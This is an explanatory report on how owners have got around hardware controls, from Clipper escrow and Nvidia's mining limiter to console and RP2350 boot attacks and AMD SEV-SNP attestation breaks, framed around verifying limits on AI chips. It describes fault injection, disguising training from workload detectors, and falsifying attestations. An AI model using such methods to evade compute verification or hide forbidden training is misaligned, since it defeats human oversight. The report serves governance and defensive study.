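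The police could discover a false field later. A 32-bit serial number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a random one would probably not belong to any chip, and the escrow agencies would have no key for it. But the police would learn this only when they tried to read a particular message, so they would never examine most false fields. When they did find one, they would still be unable to read the message.

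In 1995, Frankel and Yung published a better way for two cooperating users to disguise their evasion, after testing the underlying weakness on real Clipper chips. The users would send a genuine access field that belonged to a different session key. Its serial number would be real, so the agencies would release the right unit key, but the police would recover the wrong session key and decrypt the message into noise. A longer checksum would not prevent this, because the checksum would also be genuine.

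Clipper chips did not tie an access field to the device that sent it. An attacker could attach an innocent person's field, and the police would then obtain that person's unit key. The relay trick against location checks exploits the same weakness. Frankel and Yung proposed deriving the session key from both chips' identities. They also proposed authenticating the messages to stop users from colluding.

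### Why the designers accepted 16 bits

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published the standard, replied that the designers had known of the weakness. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* conceded that a user could block police access, but only with "substantial time and trouble". It added that criminals would be more likely to buy a device without key escrow or encrypt their messages a second time.

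NIST explained the choice of a 16-bit checksum in a fact sheet that Ferguson reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994). Industry at first opposed any checksum, because a single transmission error in the field could stop a device from working. Companies eventually accepted one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 and the serial number 32, which left 16. The designers had considered a 25-bit serial number but decided it would not allow for enough manufacturers.

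Blaze considered several repairs. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search would take about five years on one card, or a month on 60 cards. To make room for the longer checksum, the chip could leave 16 bits of the session key out of the field, and the police could find those bits by trial and error in a few seconds. Slowing each check to two seconds would lengthen the original search to about 36 hours, but honest users would wait longer too. A limit on failed attempts would let an attacker disable someone's device by adding noise to the line. NIST said that the NSA had already added safeguards to the production cards, but did not describe them.

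NIST was probably right that criminals had easier options, since Clipper was voluntary and other encryption was available. An AI company under export controls cannot easily buy an equally powerful chip without the on-chip control, so it would have more reason to spend time and money on an attack.

AT&T remained the only company to make a complete product with the chip, and the government abandoned key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks his paper may have sped this up. But he thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because software encryption was becoming almost free and the store of unit keys was a very attractive target.

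NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the Clipper episode to argue against off-switches in GPUs, claiming that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. Blaze's findings don't support that claim, because his attack removed the government's access and left the user's encryption as strong as before. The misuse of innocent people's access fields better supports Nvidia's view that such controls can harm honest users.

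### How Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn money by repeating a calculation as fast as they can, and their hash rate is the number of attempts they make per second. In early 2021, they were buying gaming GPUs in bulk, leaving few for anyone else. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced Nvidia's response on 18 February. The driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Ethereum was then the most attractive currency for GPU miners. Nvidia would also sell miners a separate line of cards.

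The driver detected mining, and signature checks were meant to stop miners from replacing the driver. The card accepted only drivers and BIOS (the card's start-up firmware) signed by Nvidia. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia described a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and BIOS, and believed users could not remove the limiter.

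Smith and Cutress (2021), writing for the technology site AnandTech in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, warned that miners needed to defeat only one driver, which would then work on every RTX 3060. Within a month, Nvidia accidentally caused such a class break itself. It sent developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that contained internal code removing the limit in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, as Smith explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021). Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date.

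Nvidia could fix the limiter only on cards it had not yet shipped. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s required driver 466.27 or later (Smith 2021, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*). Smith thought it likely that Nvidia had blown fuses in the new chips to block the old BIOS, and that the new BIOS then blocked old drivers. Nvidia also put the limiter on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

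Makers of mining software, chiefly the company NiceHash, developed the next workarounds. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) and its follow-up, *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022), give the dates and speeds of the workarounds in the table.

| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed, compared with an unrestricted card |
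|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 | 100% in some configurations |
| May 2021 | New RTX 3060 cards require a repaired driver | About 50% on the new cards |
| August 2021 | NiceHash announces a partial workaround | 70% |
| 8 May 2022 | NiceHash announces a full unlock | 100% on all limited models except two |
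| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash unlocks the last two models, which have a newer limiter | 90% |

Even partial workarounds mattered, because the limiter was meant to make mining less profitable rather than prevent it. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an unrestricted RTX 3060 made about $5 a day. At that rate, the card would earn back its $329 launch price in 66 days. If profit fell in proportion to speed, this would take 132 days at half speed and 94 days at 70%. Wccftech reported that miners could still make decent profits at 70% to 80% of full speed.

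NiceHash did not reveal how the full unlock worked, presumably to prevent Nvidia from blocking it, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested. The 90% version required one of Nvidia's own recent drivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. This suggests that miners did not have to fall back on an old driver, but it does not show whether the software fooled the detector or interfered with the driver in some other way. (Thieves also stole Nvidia's signing certificates in 2022, as "Leaked signing keys and hidden circuits" explains.)

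Nvidia had even less information about tampering than the police would have had with Clipper. The police could discover a false access field by trying to use it, but Nvidia never described the limiter as reporting anything back. Nvidia could learn of the NiceHash unlocks only because NiceHash advertised them to attract customers, which an owner hiding a disabled control would not do.

### When a control has to recognise the work

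Some miners didn't need to defeat the limiter, because it targeted Ethereum mining and they were mining another currency, Ravencoin. Before driver 470.05 became widely known, some of these miners were reported to have hacked the RTX 3060, according to Tyson's *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (2021). The limiter was running as designed on their cards, with every signature valid, while they did the kind of work that Nvidia wanted to discourage.

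In a comment below Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis argued that Nvidia's hard problem was knowing when to apply the lock, rather than making it secure. A chip can easily measure whether it is running above its rated speed, but not what a program is for. A detector can miss mining if it is too narrow, or slow legitimate programs if it is too broad. Nvidia also looked for indirect signs of a mining machine, such as a narrow connection to the computer or the lack of a monitor. These are easy to measure, but a miner could presumably pass the monitor test by plugging one in.

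A chip that enforced limits on AI training would face the same problem, because it would have to distinguish training from inference (using a finished model to answer requests), and both can run on the same hardware. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to do this with the GPU's routine readings, such as power use, temperature and memory use. Their detector was 98.2% accurate overall and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. They then let the evader study the detector's internals. After retraining, the detector caught between 43% and 87% of new disguises designed with that knowledge.

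These results assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings. Measuring the power supply from outside the chip avoids that assumption. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an external detector that distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A version trained to resist disguises caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises tested, but did worse against the fourth.

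A detector could instead check whether the GPU is doing the work its owner declared, without having to predict every disguise. Kimpson (2026) tested this method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of forbidden training, including training under five disguises. The method depends on complete and accurate recordings of the permitted work, and an owner who could corrupt them might make forbidden work look normal.

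A control is also easier to learn to evade when its response shows the owner whether an attempt worked. Blaze could see at once whether his card had accepted a guess, and a miner could tell from the hash rate whether the limiter had reacted. An AI chip that slowed down whenever it detected training would give its owner the same feedback. A chip that sent encrypted findings to the verifier would not, although an owner with a copy of the detector could still test evasion methods on it privately.

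## How game consoles and the RP2350 were made to skip their own security checks

Users got around the Clipper chip and Nvidia's mining limiter while the protected code kept running as designed. Game console owners have instead tried to replace the protected code. A console runs only software that its maker has signed, which blocks pirated games but also programs that owners write themselves. Many owners want to remove this restriction, and they can work on the machine at home for as long as they like. Consoles have therefore been a long-running public test of how well secure boot holds up against the people it restricts.

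### A mistake that Nvidia could not correct in chips already sold

On 24 April 2018, the hacking group ReSwitched published a flaw in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia processor inside the Nintendo Switch. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Temkin (2018) traced it to the boot ROM, the read-only code in the chip's root of trust. The boot ROM includes a recovery mode for loading software over a USB cable. One routine in that mode let the connected computer set how much data the chip would copy. An attacker could make the chip copy enough data to overwrite memory the boot ROM was using, and then run their own code before the chip had blocked access to its secrets.

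Secure boot failed because its designers assumed that the boot ROM contained no serious mistake. An attacker could get past it without forging a signature. The attack required physical access to the USB connection, according to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018), but a console's owner always has that access. Nintendo had shipped about 15 million Switches by then, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*, and the flaw was a class break, meaning that the same attack worked on nearly all of them.

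Nvidia's Tegra chips have spare fuses in which a manufacturer can record small corrections to the boot ROM's code. But before a device leaves the factory, the manufacturer blows another fuse that blocks access to them, so Temkin could not propose a repair for devices already sold. An ordinary update would not help either, because an attacker can exploit the boot ROM before any updated software runs.

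Nintendo could still fix the flaw in new consoles. *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new, more hack-resistant Switch hardware* (Orland, 2018) reported that some Switches in shops by July 2018 were no longer vulnerable, based on the findings of a hacker known as SciresM. These consoles had old firmware, which suggests that Nintendo had fixed them before the flaw became public. ReSwitched and another group, fail0verflow, had separately found similar attacks and warned Nintendo and Nvidia months earlier. Orland thought the fix might make older consoles more attractive to hackers. Similarly, AI chips with a known boot flaw could become more valuable to smugglers.

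Cisco (2018), which used the Tegra X1 in some of its products, worked around the problem with a software update that apparently disables recovery mode permanently. This suits customers who want their equipment secure, but an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw would not install the update. When the owner is the attacker, the remaining repair is to take vulnerable devices out of service and replace them. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, warns that operators may have to do this.

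Temkin had planned to publish in June unless someone else released the attack first. She argued for prompt disclosure because other groups appeared to have the same attack or an equivalent one, and one of them said it would sell its version. At least one group therefore intended to profit from removing the control before the public knew how the attack worked.

### How a fault defeats correct code

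Careful programming and review can reduce the risk of a mistake like Nvidia's. Fault injection is harder to prevent because it can defeat even a program with no mistakes.

A processor checks a signature by running a series of instructions. Near the end, it compares two values and either continues or stops. If the supply voltage collapses for an instant at the right moment, the processor may skip the instruction that would have stopped it and run the unapproved code, even though the checking program is correct. Timing is the main difficulty. An error of a nanosecond can cause a crash instead of a bypass, according to the technology site TechSpot.

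Modders used a related method, the Reset Glitch Hack, to get past the start-up checks on Microsoft's Xbox 360. They sent pulses along the reset line, the electrical line that restarts the processor. These pulses were too short to cause a proper restart but long enough to disturb a calculation.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One to withstand such attacks. The console went on sale on 22 November 2013, and no one publicly broke its boot ROM for a little over twelve years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse conference in early 2026.

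The abstract of his talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), explains why the boot ROM was the target. Microsoft had protected each layer of software separately and tied it to keys that changed between versions. An attacker who broke one version could not use that success to decrypt the next, and Microsoft could repair the flaw with an update. Only the boot ROM lay outside this arrangement. It runs on the Platform Security Processor, a small processor inside the console's main AMD chip. (Researchers have also used voltage faults against the security processor in AMD's server chips, which "How AMD's SEV-SNP reported protection that had not been set up" covers.)

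Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives the fullest written account of the console's defences. The boot ROM had only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which left little room for mistakes. It required two kinds of signature, and a memory protection unit kept data from running as code. Error-correcting codes protected the instructions on their way to the processor. Microsoft had also disabled the debugging connections and added random delays, so an attacker could not easily tell when an important instruction would run.

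Gaasedelen worked out what the processor was doing from indirect signs such as its power consumption. His attack needed two voltage faults during one start-up. The first made the processor skip the code that sets up memory protection. The second corrupted a copying operation, and the processor jumped to data that he had supplied. Each fault succeeded about 1% of the time, so the chance of both was

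0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

A machine can repeat the attempt automatically. If each restart took one second (an illustrative figure), 10,000 attempts would take just under three hours. iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* gives a much lower success rate of about one start-up in a million, and a million attempts at the same speed would take nearly 12 days. The difference may come from the search for the right timing, which alone took millions of attempts.

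The attacker also has to modify each console by soldering a small controller to the main circuit board and removing some capacitors, which smooth the power supply, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. The attack works only on the original Xbox One, not the later One S and One X. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will build a small add-on device to automate the faults. That would lower the skill needed, but someone would still have to install the device in every console.

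The attack gives complete control of the original model. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report that describes unsigned code running at every level and access to the security processor, which lets an attacker decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft cannot fix these consoles with an update.

The attack's timing would matter even more on an AI chip. Gaasedelen's code took over before the processor had derived any keys or enforced any signatures. The H100 derives its attestation key partly from firmware measurements, but this protects the chip only if the code taking the measurements is intact. An attacker who controlled a chip as early as Gaasedelen did could probably supply the measurements of approved firmware, run something else and still produce a valid attestation.

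Twelve years is a good result, but it partly reflects hackers' lack of interest. They had broken the rival PlayStation 4 by 2016. That year, Microsoft began letting Xbox One owners install their own programs through an official developer mode, and Kotaku relays the view that this removed the main reason to attack the console. A company that could not legally buy enough AI chips would have a much stronger motive and the money to hire a whole team.

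AI tools may also be making this work easier. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod First Wins*, reported in October that amateurs were using them to take apart games and find ways around console restrictions. Reverse engineering was a large part of Gaasedelen's effort, and AI tools could plausibly speed it up, though Barr's report does not show that AI can plan a voltage attack on a hardened boot ROM.

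### Raspberry Pi's $20,000 challenge

Nobody knows how many capable people tried to break the Xbox One, so its record is hard to interpret. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of inexpensive computers, ran a more informative test by paying people to attack one of its chips.

The RP2350, which Raspberry Pi released in August 2024, is a microcontroller, a small processor for controlling other devices. It is far simpler than an AI chip but has several of the same protections. Its secure boot relies on keys and settings in a memory that the manufacturer can write only once. This memory uses antifuses, tiny elements that become permanently conductive when written. Detectors halt the chip if they sense a voltage glitch. A separate coprocessor adds random delays and checks that the program runs its steps in the right order.

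Raspberry Pi announced the challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, offering $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the RP2350's write-once memory within a month (Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*). Contestants could use hardware or software attacks to get the 128-bit secret. The rules required secure boot to be on and debugging off, and contestants had to deal with the chip's glitch detectors (Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge has been beaten*).

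Nobody won in the first month. Raspberry Pi doubled the prize to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year, and then received four valid entries. It had promised only one prize but paid the full amount for each of the four, as it announced in *Security through transparency*. The security company Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest.

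| Finder | Method | What the design relied on | Workaround for existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cutting power to the write-once memory for an instant | A test reading that should reveal a power fault | None |
| Marius Muench | One voltage fault during a USB restart | An earlier check that later code did not repeat | Disable one restart mode |
| Kévin Courdesses | One laser pulse to the back of the chip | The signature check examining the same firmware that the chip would run | None |
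| IOActive, a security company | Imaging the memory with a focused ion beam | The difficulty of reading antifuses | Store each bit as a pair of opposite values |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | Two instructions that lock the memory | Disable USB start-up, and with it USB firmware updates |

Cullen's attack worked because of a check meant to detect power failure. Whenever the chip read its security settings, it also read a known value from the same memory, which should have come back wrong if the power had failed. However, the unpowered memory could keep returning the last value it had read, which was the known value. The check therefore passed, and the chip used the same value as its security settings. That value happened to turn debugging back on, which made the secret straightforward to read.

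*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes several gaps in the glitch detectors. Raspberry Pi had calibrated them for the chip's normal speed of 150 MHz, but the USB start-up code that Muench attacked runs on a slower clock. The detectors also measure voltage only at particular places on the chip, so they might not register Hextree's electromagnetic pulses, which affected a small area. Courdesses chose a laser for a similar reason.

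IOActive's attack was incomplete. Its images showed whether at least one of two neighbouring bits was a 1, but could not tell which. The company thought that more work on each bit might separate them, and that the technique would probably apply to antifuse memories in general. It had not tested any others. ("How smart cards and hardware security modules hold up when opened" covers such invasive attacks on better-protected chips.)

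Raspberry Pi did not publish equipment prices, but it said that Courdesses had built his laser system on a limited budget, and it admitted that it had overestimated the cost and complexity of laser attacks. Focused ion beam instruments are expensive, but some universities rent theirs out for a few hundred dollars an hour or less. In some cases, labour probably cost more than equipment. Muench described months of work with many dead ends. Even so, a $20,000 prize, less than many buyers have paid for a single H100, was enough to attract several successful teams.

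Muench and colleagues list fixes in later versions of the chip for four of the five attacks, three in revision A3 and one in revision A4, but none for the ion-beam attack. The new revisions don't protect chips already in use. Owners of those chips have to rely on the workarounds, and two of the attacks have no workaround.

The evidence an inspector could find afterwards would depend on the method. Courdesses had to grind away part of the chip's package, and an ion beam also needs access to the silicon, so both attacks would probably leave visible damage. Voltage and electromagnetic faults can be induced without marking the chip itself. An owner who had used such a fault to copy an attestation key could restore the original circuit board and return the chip to service with the key still valid.

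### What a public challenge can show

Most chipmakers prefer not to discuss their chips' weaknesses. This secrecy slows attackers, and it forced Gaasedelen to reconstruct the behaviour of a processor he could not observe directly. But if no attack has been published, a verifier cannot tell whether the chip is strong, few people have tried to break it, or someone has succeeded and said nothing. The Xbox One's record fits the first two explanations, and the group that planned to sell its Switch attack shows that the third is realistic.

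An open challenge replaces some of this guesswork with evidence of how hard an attack is. After the RP2350 contest, Raspberry Pi knew that an individual or small team could defeat its protections within about five months. It also learned that it had misjudged the cost of lasers and overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked and how hard it was to inject several faults reliably. A design review might have missed these errors, because the reviewers could have shared the designers' assumptions.

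A hacking challenge that nobody wins is much weaker evidence about a chip's security than one that somebody wins. If Raspberry Pi had ended its challenge after the first month, it could have advertised the RP2350 as having survived a public hacking contest. The chip already had its flaws, but contestants needed more time to find them. So a verifier should ask how long a test lasted, how large the prize was, and whether the testers had the equipment of a serious attacker.

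Publication also helps attackers. When a reader raised this objection, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, Eben Upton, agreed that the best policy may change as the number of vulnerable devices in use grows. Raspberry Pi ran its contest soon after launch to repair the chip before customers relied on it widely. The same timing would suit an AI chip with an on-chip control. A government could require a long contest on early samples and delay mass production until the manufacturer had dealt with the results. Testing the chip only after a hundred thousand had gone abroad would leave the verifier with published attacks and no way to repair the hardware.

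The RP2350's results do not apply directly to AI chips. A modern GPU has much smaller circuits, draws far more power and is harder to disturb in one precise place. But its security depends on a small processor running a short start-up program, much like the ones that failed here. Outsiders have not had a comparable chance to test that part of Nvidia's GPUs.

### Catching modified consoles online

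Besides using secure boot, console makers run the online services that many games need and can exclude modified consoles from them. Orland reported in July 2018 that Nintendo was still banning hacked Switches from its network.

These bans show that secretly disabling a control involves two tasks: removing the control and hiding the removal. On the Switch, an owner had to get the console to run unsigned code and then make it still appear unmodified to Nintendo's servers. The boot flaw made the first task easy on any Switch that had it. For the second, the owner's software had to respond to the servers as an ordinary console would, and the owner might not know everything that Nintendo examined.

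An attacker who controls the boot ROM can hide more easily, because they can alter any program that later reports on the console and may be able to read its secret keys. But this doesn't let them change records the maker already holds. For example, the maker can notice when a console with no purchase history starts playing dozens of games online, even if the console's own reports are convincing. A verifier of AI chips could similarly compare a chip's reports with sales records and electricity bills.

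Bans are an incomplete measure of cheating because a maker can count only the modified consoles it detects. Owners can also learn from a ban, much as miners learned from their hash rate. Someone with several consoles can risk one to find out which changes Nintendo detects. Delaying the ban would make it harder to tell which change led to it.

The threat of a ban deters only owners who want something from the maker. A Switch owner who plays offline loses little from a ban, and an AI company can train a model on chips without connecting them to the manufacturer. To deter that company in the same way, a verifier would need to control something the company continues to need, such as licence renewals or permission to buy more chips.

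## How AMD's SEV-SNP reported protection that had not been set up

The attacks on consoles and the RP2350 made a chip run code it should have refused, or give up a secret. Researchers at ETH Zurich found a different kind of failure in AMD's server processors. AMD's genuine security firmware ran without an error and signed valid attestations, but the protection it was supposed to set up was missing.

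SEV-SNP is AMD's version of the confidential virtual machine, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer in their clouds. The server's operator corresponds to a chip's owner, and the customer, who relies on the attestation, corresponds to the verifier. AMD's threat model treats most of the operator's software as hostile, including the hypervisor, which creates and manages virtual machines, and the UEFI, the motherboard's start-up firmware (often called the BIOS).

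### How SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine

Earlier versions of the technology encrypted a virtual machine's memory but let the hypervisor rearrange it. In an example from *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025), a hostile hypervisor could not usefully edit an encrypted password-checking program, but it could swap the memory page holding the password check for one whose code always reported success.

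SEV-SNP prevents this with a Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and where the page belongs. The processor consults the table before it allows a write. A page is 4 KiB and its entry takes 16 bytes, so a server with 4 TiB of memory needs

4 TiB ÷ 4 KiB × 16 bytes = 16 GiB

for the table alone. That is far too much to keep on the chip, so AMD stores the table in ordinary memory, where some of its entries protect the table itself. This works once the table is complete, but something else has to protect it while it is being filled.

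The Platform Security Processor (PSP), which AMD also put in the Xbox One's chip, does that job. It runs firmware signed by AMD and is the root of trust. The PSP fills in the table at start-up and later keeps a record for each virtual machine. The record includes a fingerprint of the software the machine started with and a flag that shows whether debugging is allowed. If debugging is allowed, the hypervisor can have the PSP decrypt or change the machine's memory.

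The PSP uses this record when it signs an attestation. It encrypts the record but does not check whether anyone has altered the encrypted version, so only the table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. An operator who can change the table can therefore change the attestation's contents.

### Three ways to corrupt the table

**RMPocalypse** exploited a missing barrier. According to AMD's published code, two barriers should stop the main processor cores from writing to the table while the PSP fills it. Schlüter and Shinde found by experiment that only the one at the entrance to main memory was working. The cores could still prepare a write in their own caches (small, fast memories beside each core) and release it after the PSP removed that barrier. Changing one well-chosen entry was enough to gain control of the whole table.

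Once they controlled the table, they could switch on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. They could not read the encrypted flag, but each random change had a 50% chance of turning it on, so ten attempts had a 99.9% chance of success (1 − (1/2)¹⁰). Ten attempts took at most 7.2 milliseconds.

The **Fabricked** attack kept the PSP's writes from reaching the table. AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon and connects them with an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routes on this network because only the board's maker knows which devices are attached. The firmware should then have the PSP lock those routes. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that the PSP never checked that the routes were locked, and that the network applied the rules for attached devices to the PSP's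 memory traffic before the rules for memory. By changing the device rules, they sent the PSP's writes to an address where no device received them, so the table stayed as the hypervisor had left it.

AMD had anticipated part of this danger, so the PSP checked that the table was in real memory and did not overlap with any device. But the PSP relied on a routing map that the attacker could make outdated. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (2026), SEV-SNP still reported a successful start.

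**Mior** sent the writes to a graphics card instead. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers think the PSP reads some values back to confirm that they arrived, and the card could return the expected values. Start-up again finished without errors, although part of the real table, including the entry protecting the table itself, was never filled in. The attack also worked with an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

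AMD calls its recent processor generations Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. The table gives the access and the evidence for each attack.

| | RMPocalypse | Fabricked | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Hypervisor | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card |
| **Chips tested** | EPYC 7313 (Zen 3), 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | EPYC 9135 | EPYC 9135 |
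| **Success rate** | 100% | 100% | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts |
| **What attestation still showed** | Debugging off, or the fingerprint of approved software | Debugging off, or the fingerprint of approved software | The fingerprint of harmless software |
| **Reported to AMD** | 3 February 2025 | 3 August 2025 | By 12 August 2026, the date of AMD's first fix |
| **Made public** | October 2025 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
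| **Fix** | New firmware for all three generations | 26 November to 15 December 2025 for the main server chips | PSP firmware dated 12 August 2026; motherboard firmware planned for December |

The 100% figure for RMPocalypse comes from The Hacker News (2025). Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, which implies, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%. That rate applies only to the one processor tested. The researchers suspect that Mior also works on Zen 3 and Zen 4, but they had no suitable motherboards for those chips.

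The Xbox One attack, by contrast, worked about once in 10,000 attempts and required soldering. An operator could prepare the software for Fabricked once and install it on every compatible server at little extra cost per machine, which makes it a class break. Some motherboards reject modified firmware, but a large operator can order boards that accept it.

### What a verifier would have seen

Suppose a verifier puts a workload meter inside a confidential virtual machine on the owner's server. At start-up, the verifier receives a signed attestation from a genuine AMD chip, containing the meter's expected fingerprint. The owner then uses the corrupted table to edit the meter's count. The meter keeps sending reports, and nothing in the attestation shows that its memory is no longer protected.

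This is the closest published analogue to secretly disabling an on-chip control. With Clipper, the police could discover a false access field when they tried to use it. Here, the verifier would have a correct signature from a root of trust that had completed its start-up, and no later step would reveal the deception. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the PSP relies on the internal network to deliver its writes. The PSP's record of having set up the protection can therefore be wrong even though no one has tampered with its code.

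More frequent attestation would not necessarily help, because a virtual machine's attestation requests pass through the hypervisor. An owner who controls the hypervisor can see each request coming and put the expected fingerprint in place just before the PSP signs. Schlüter and Shinde also note that an attacker can restore the machine's original record after using the debugging functions.

The analogy is limited because the researchers broke a customer's privacy in a laboratory and did not try to remove a limit on computing. A control in a GPU's firmware also might not use a table like AMD's. But any control that a security processor has to configure elsewhere on the chip could fail in the same way, if the processor reports that it sent the settings and nobody tests whether they took effect. Mior suggests that reading the settings back is a poor test when the owner can redirect the reading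 too. A more convincing test would attempt something the control should prevent, over a path the owner cannot alter.

AMD's severity scores can also mislead a verifier. RMPocalypse and Fabricked each received 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights on the server. Most computer users would struggle to get those rights, but the server's owner already has them.

### Why the attacks keep coming

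These three attacks are part of a longer series from the same university. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the PSP write values chosen by the attacker. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the PSP work from out-of-date copies of memory, and succeeded every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips. That makes five complete or near-complete breaks of SEV-SNP's protection between October 2025 and November 2026. The Mior team says the flaw it exploited is unrelated to the one behind Fabricked, so repairing one did not remove the other.

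The researchers blame the complexity of the internal network. Its settings are spread over dozens of components, and they think it is impossible to test exhaustively. Five attacks in about a year support their view. A dedicated AI chip could be simpler, but modern GPUs also combine many components that firmware has to configure at start-up.

These flaws don't show that AMD's chips are weaker than Intel's. AMD has published much of the PSP's source code, which helped the researchers find the flaws. They had hoped to study Intel's equivalent checks too, but gave up because Intel keeps them secret. The lack of similar published attacks on Intel's chips may therefore reflect how little outsiders can examine. The same caution applies to Nvidia's GPUs.

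### Attacks that do not need the table

The Hacker News described a second attack alongside Mior, called Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google. It can read a virtual machine's data but not change it. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved data stays in the processor's cache, and the hypervisor can infer it from small timing differences. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had modified to pause while the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could use an existing method to step through the program until the key appeared. If a workload meter signed its reports with a key in such a machine, an owner who extracted the key could sign false reports on any computer.

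An earlier flaw affected microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor core carries out more complex operations. AMD can change microcode after sale, and the processor should accept only changes signed by AMD. Researchers at Google reported that read-only code in AMD's processors checked these signatures improperly, and AMD disclosed the flaw in February 2025. An attacker with administrator rights could load their own microcode and defeat SEV-SNP. Since microcode helps to enforce the Reverse Map Table, an owner might leave the table intact but load microcode that doesn't enforce it.

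This flaw affected every generation of AMD's EPYC server chips from the first to Zen 5. It was in read-only code, like the flaw in the Nintendo Switch, but AMD could repair it by updating the microcode. AMD released most server fixes in mid-December 2024, seven weeks before the announcement. It didn't add Zen 5 to the list of affected products until April 2025, and it planned to release a fix that same month.

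Voltage attacks are harder to repair because they target the PSP itself. In the 2021 paper *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, which Schlüter and colleagues cite, Buhren, Jacob, Krachenfels and Seifert investigated the PSP's start-up sequence and power supply and used fault injection against an earlier version of SEV. An attacker who took over the PSP as early in start-up as Gaasedelen did on the Xbox One could presumably make it report any firmware version, including a repaired one.

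SEV-SNP's threat model excludes attackers with physical access, so AMD decides case by case whether to respond to them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the PSP. AMD called the attack out of scope but issued mitigations anyway. It declined to issue mitigations for the attack on memory addressing described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). ("How stolen attestation keys undid Intel SGX and TDX" covers interposer attacks of this kind, which also affect AMD.) A chip's owner has physical access to it, so a verifier dealing with the owner would need a firmer commitment from AMD to mitigate physical attacks.

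### Refusing old firmware

Most of these flaws can be repaired, unlike the boot ROM flaws in the Switch and the Xbox One. Schlüter and colleagues propose that the PSP itself lock the network's routes, or refuse to start SEV-SNP if they are unlocked, and then build a new memory map. They also propose that the network route the PSP's writes by the rules for memory. They could not tell whether the second repair would need a new generation of processors, but the first is enough to stop Fabricked.

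A fix helps a verifier only if the owner installs it. SEV-SNP includes firmware version numbers in its attestations so that a verifier can reject any chip whose firmware is too old. For Zen 5 server chips, the server maker Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists a security patch level of 4 for the RMPocalypse fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) requires at least level 5 for the Fabricked fix. A verifier who kept the minimum at 4 would still accept chips that were vulnerable to Fabricked.

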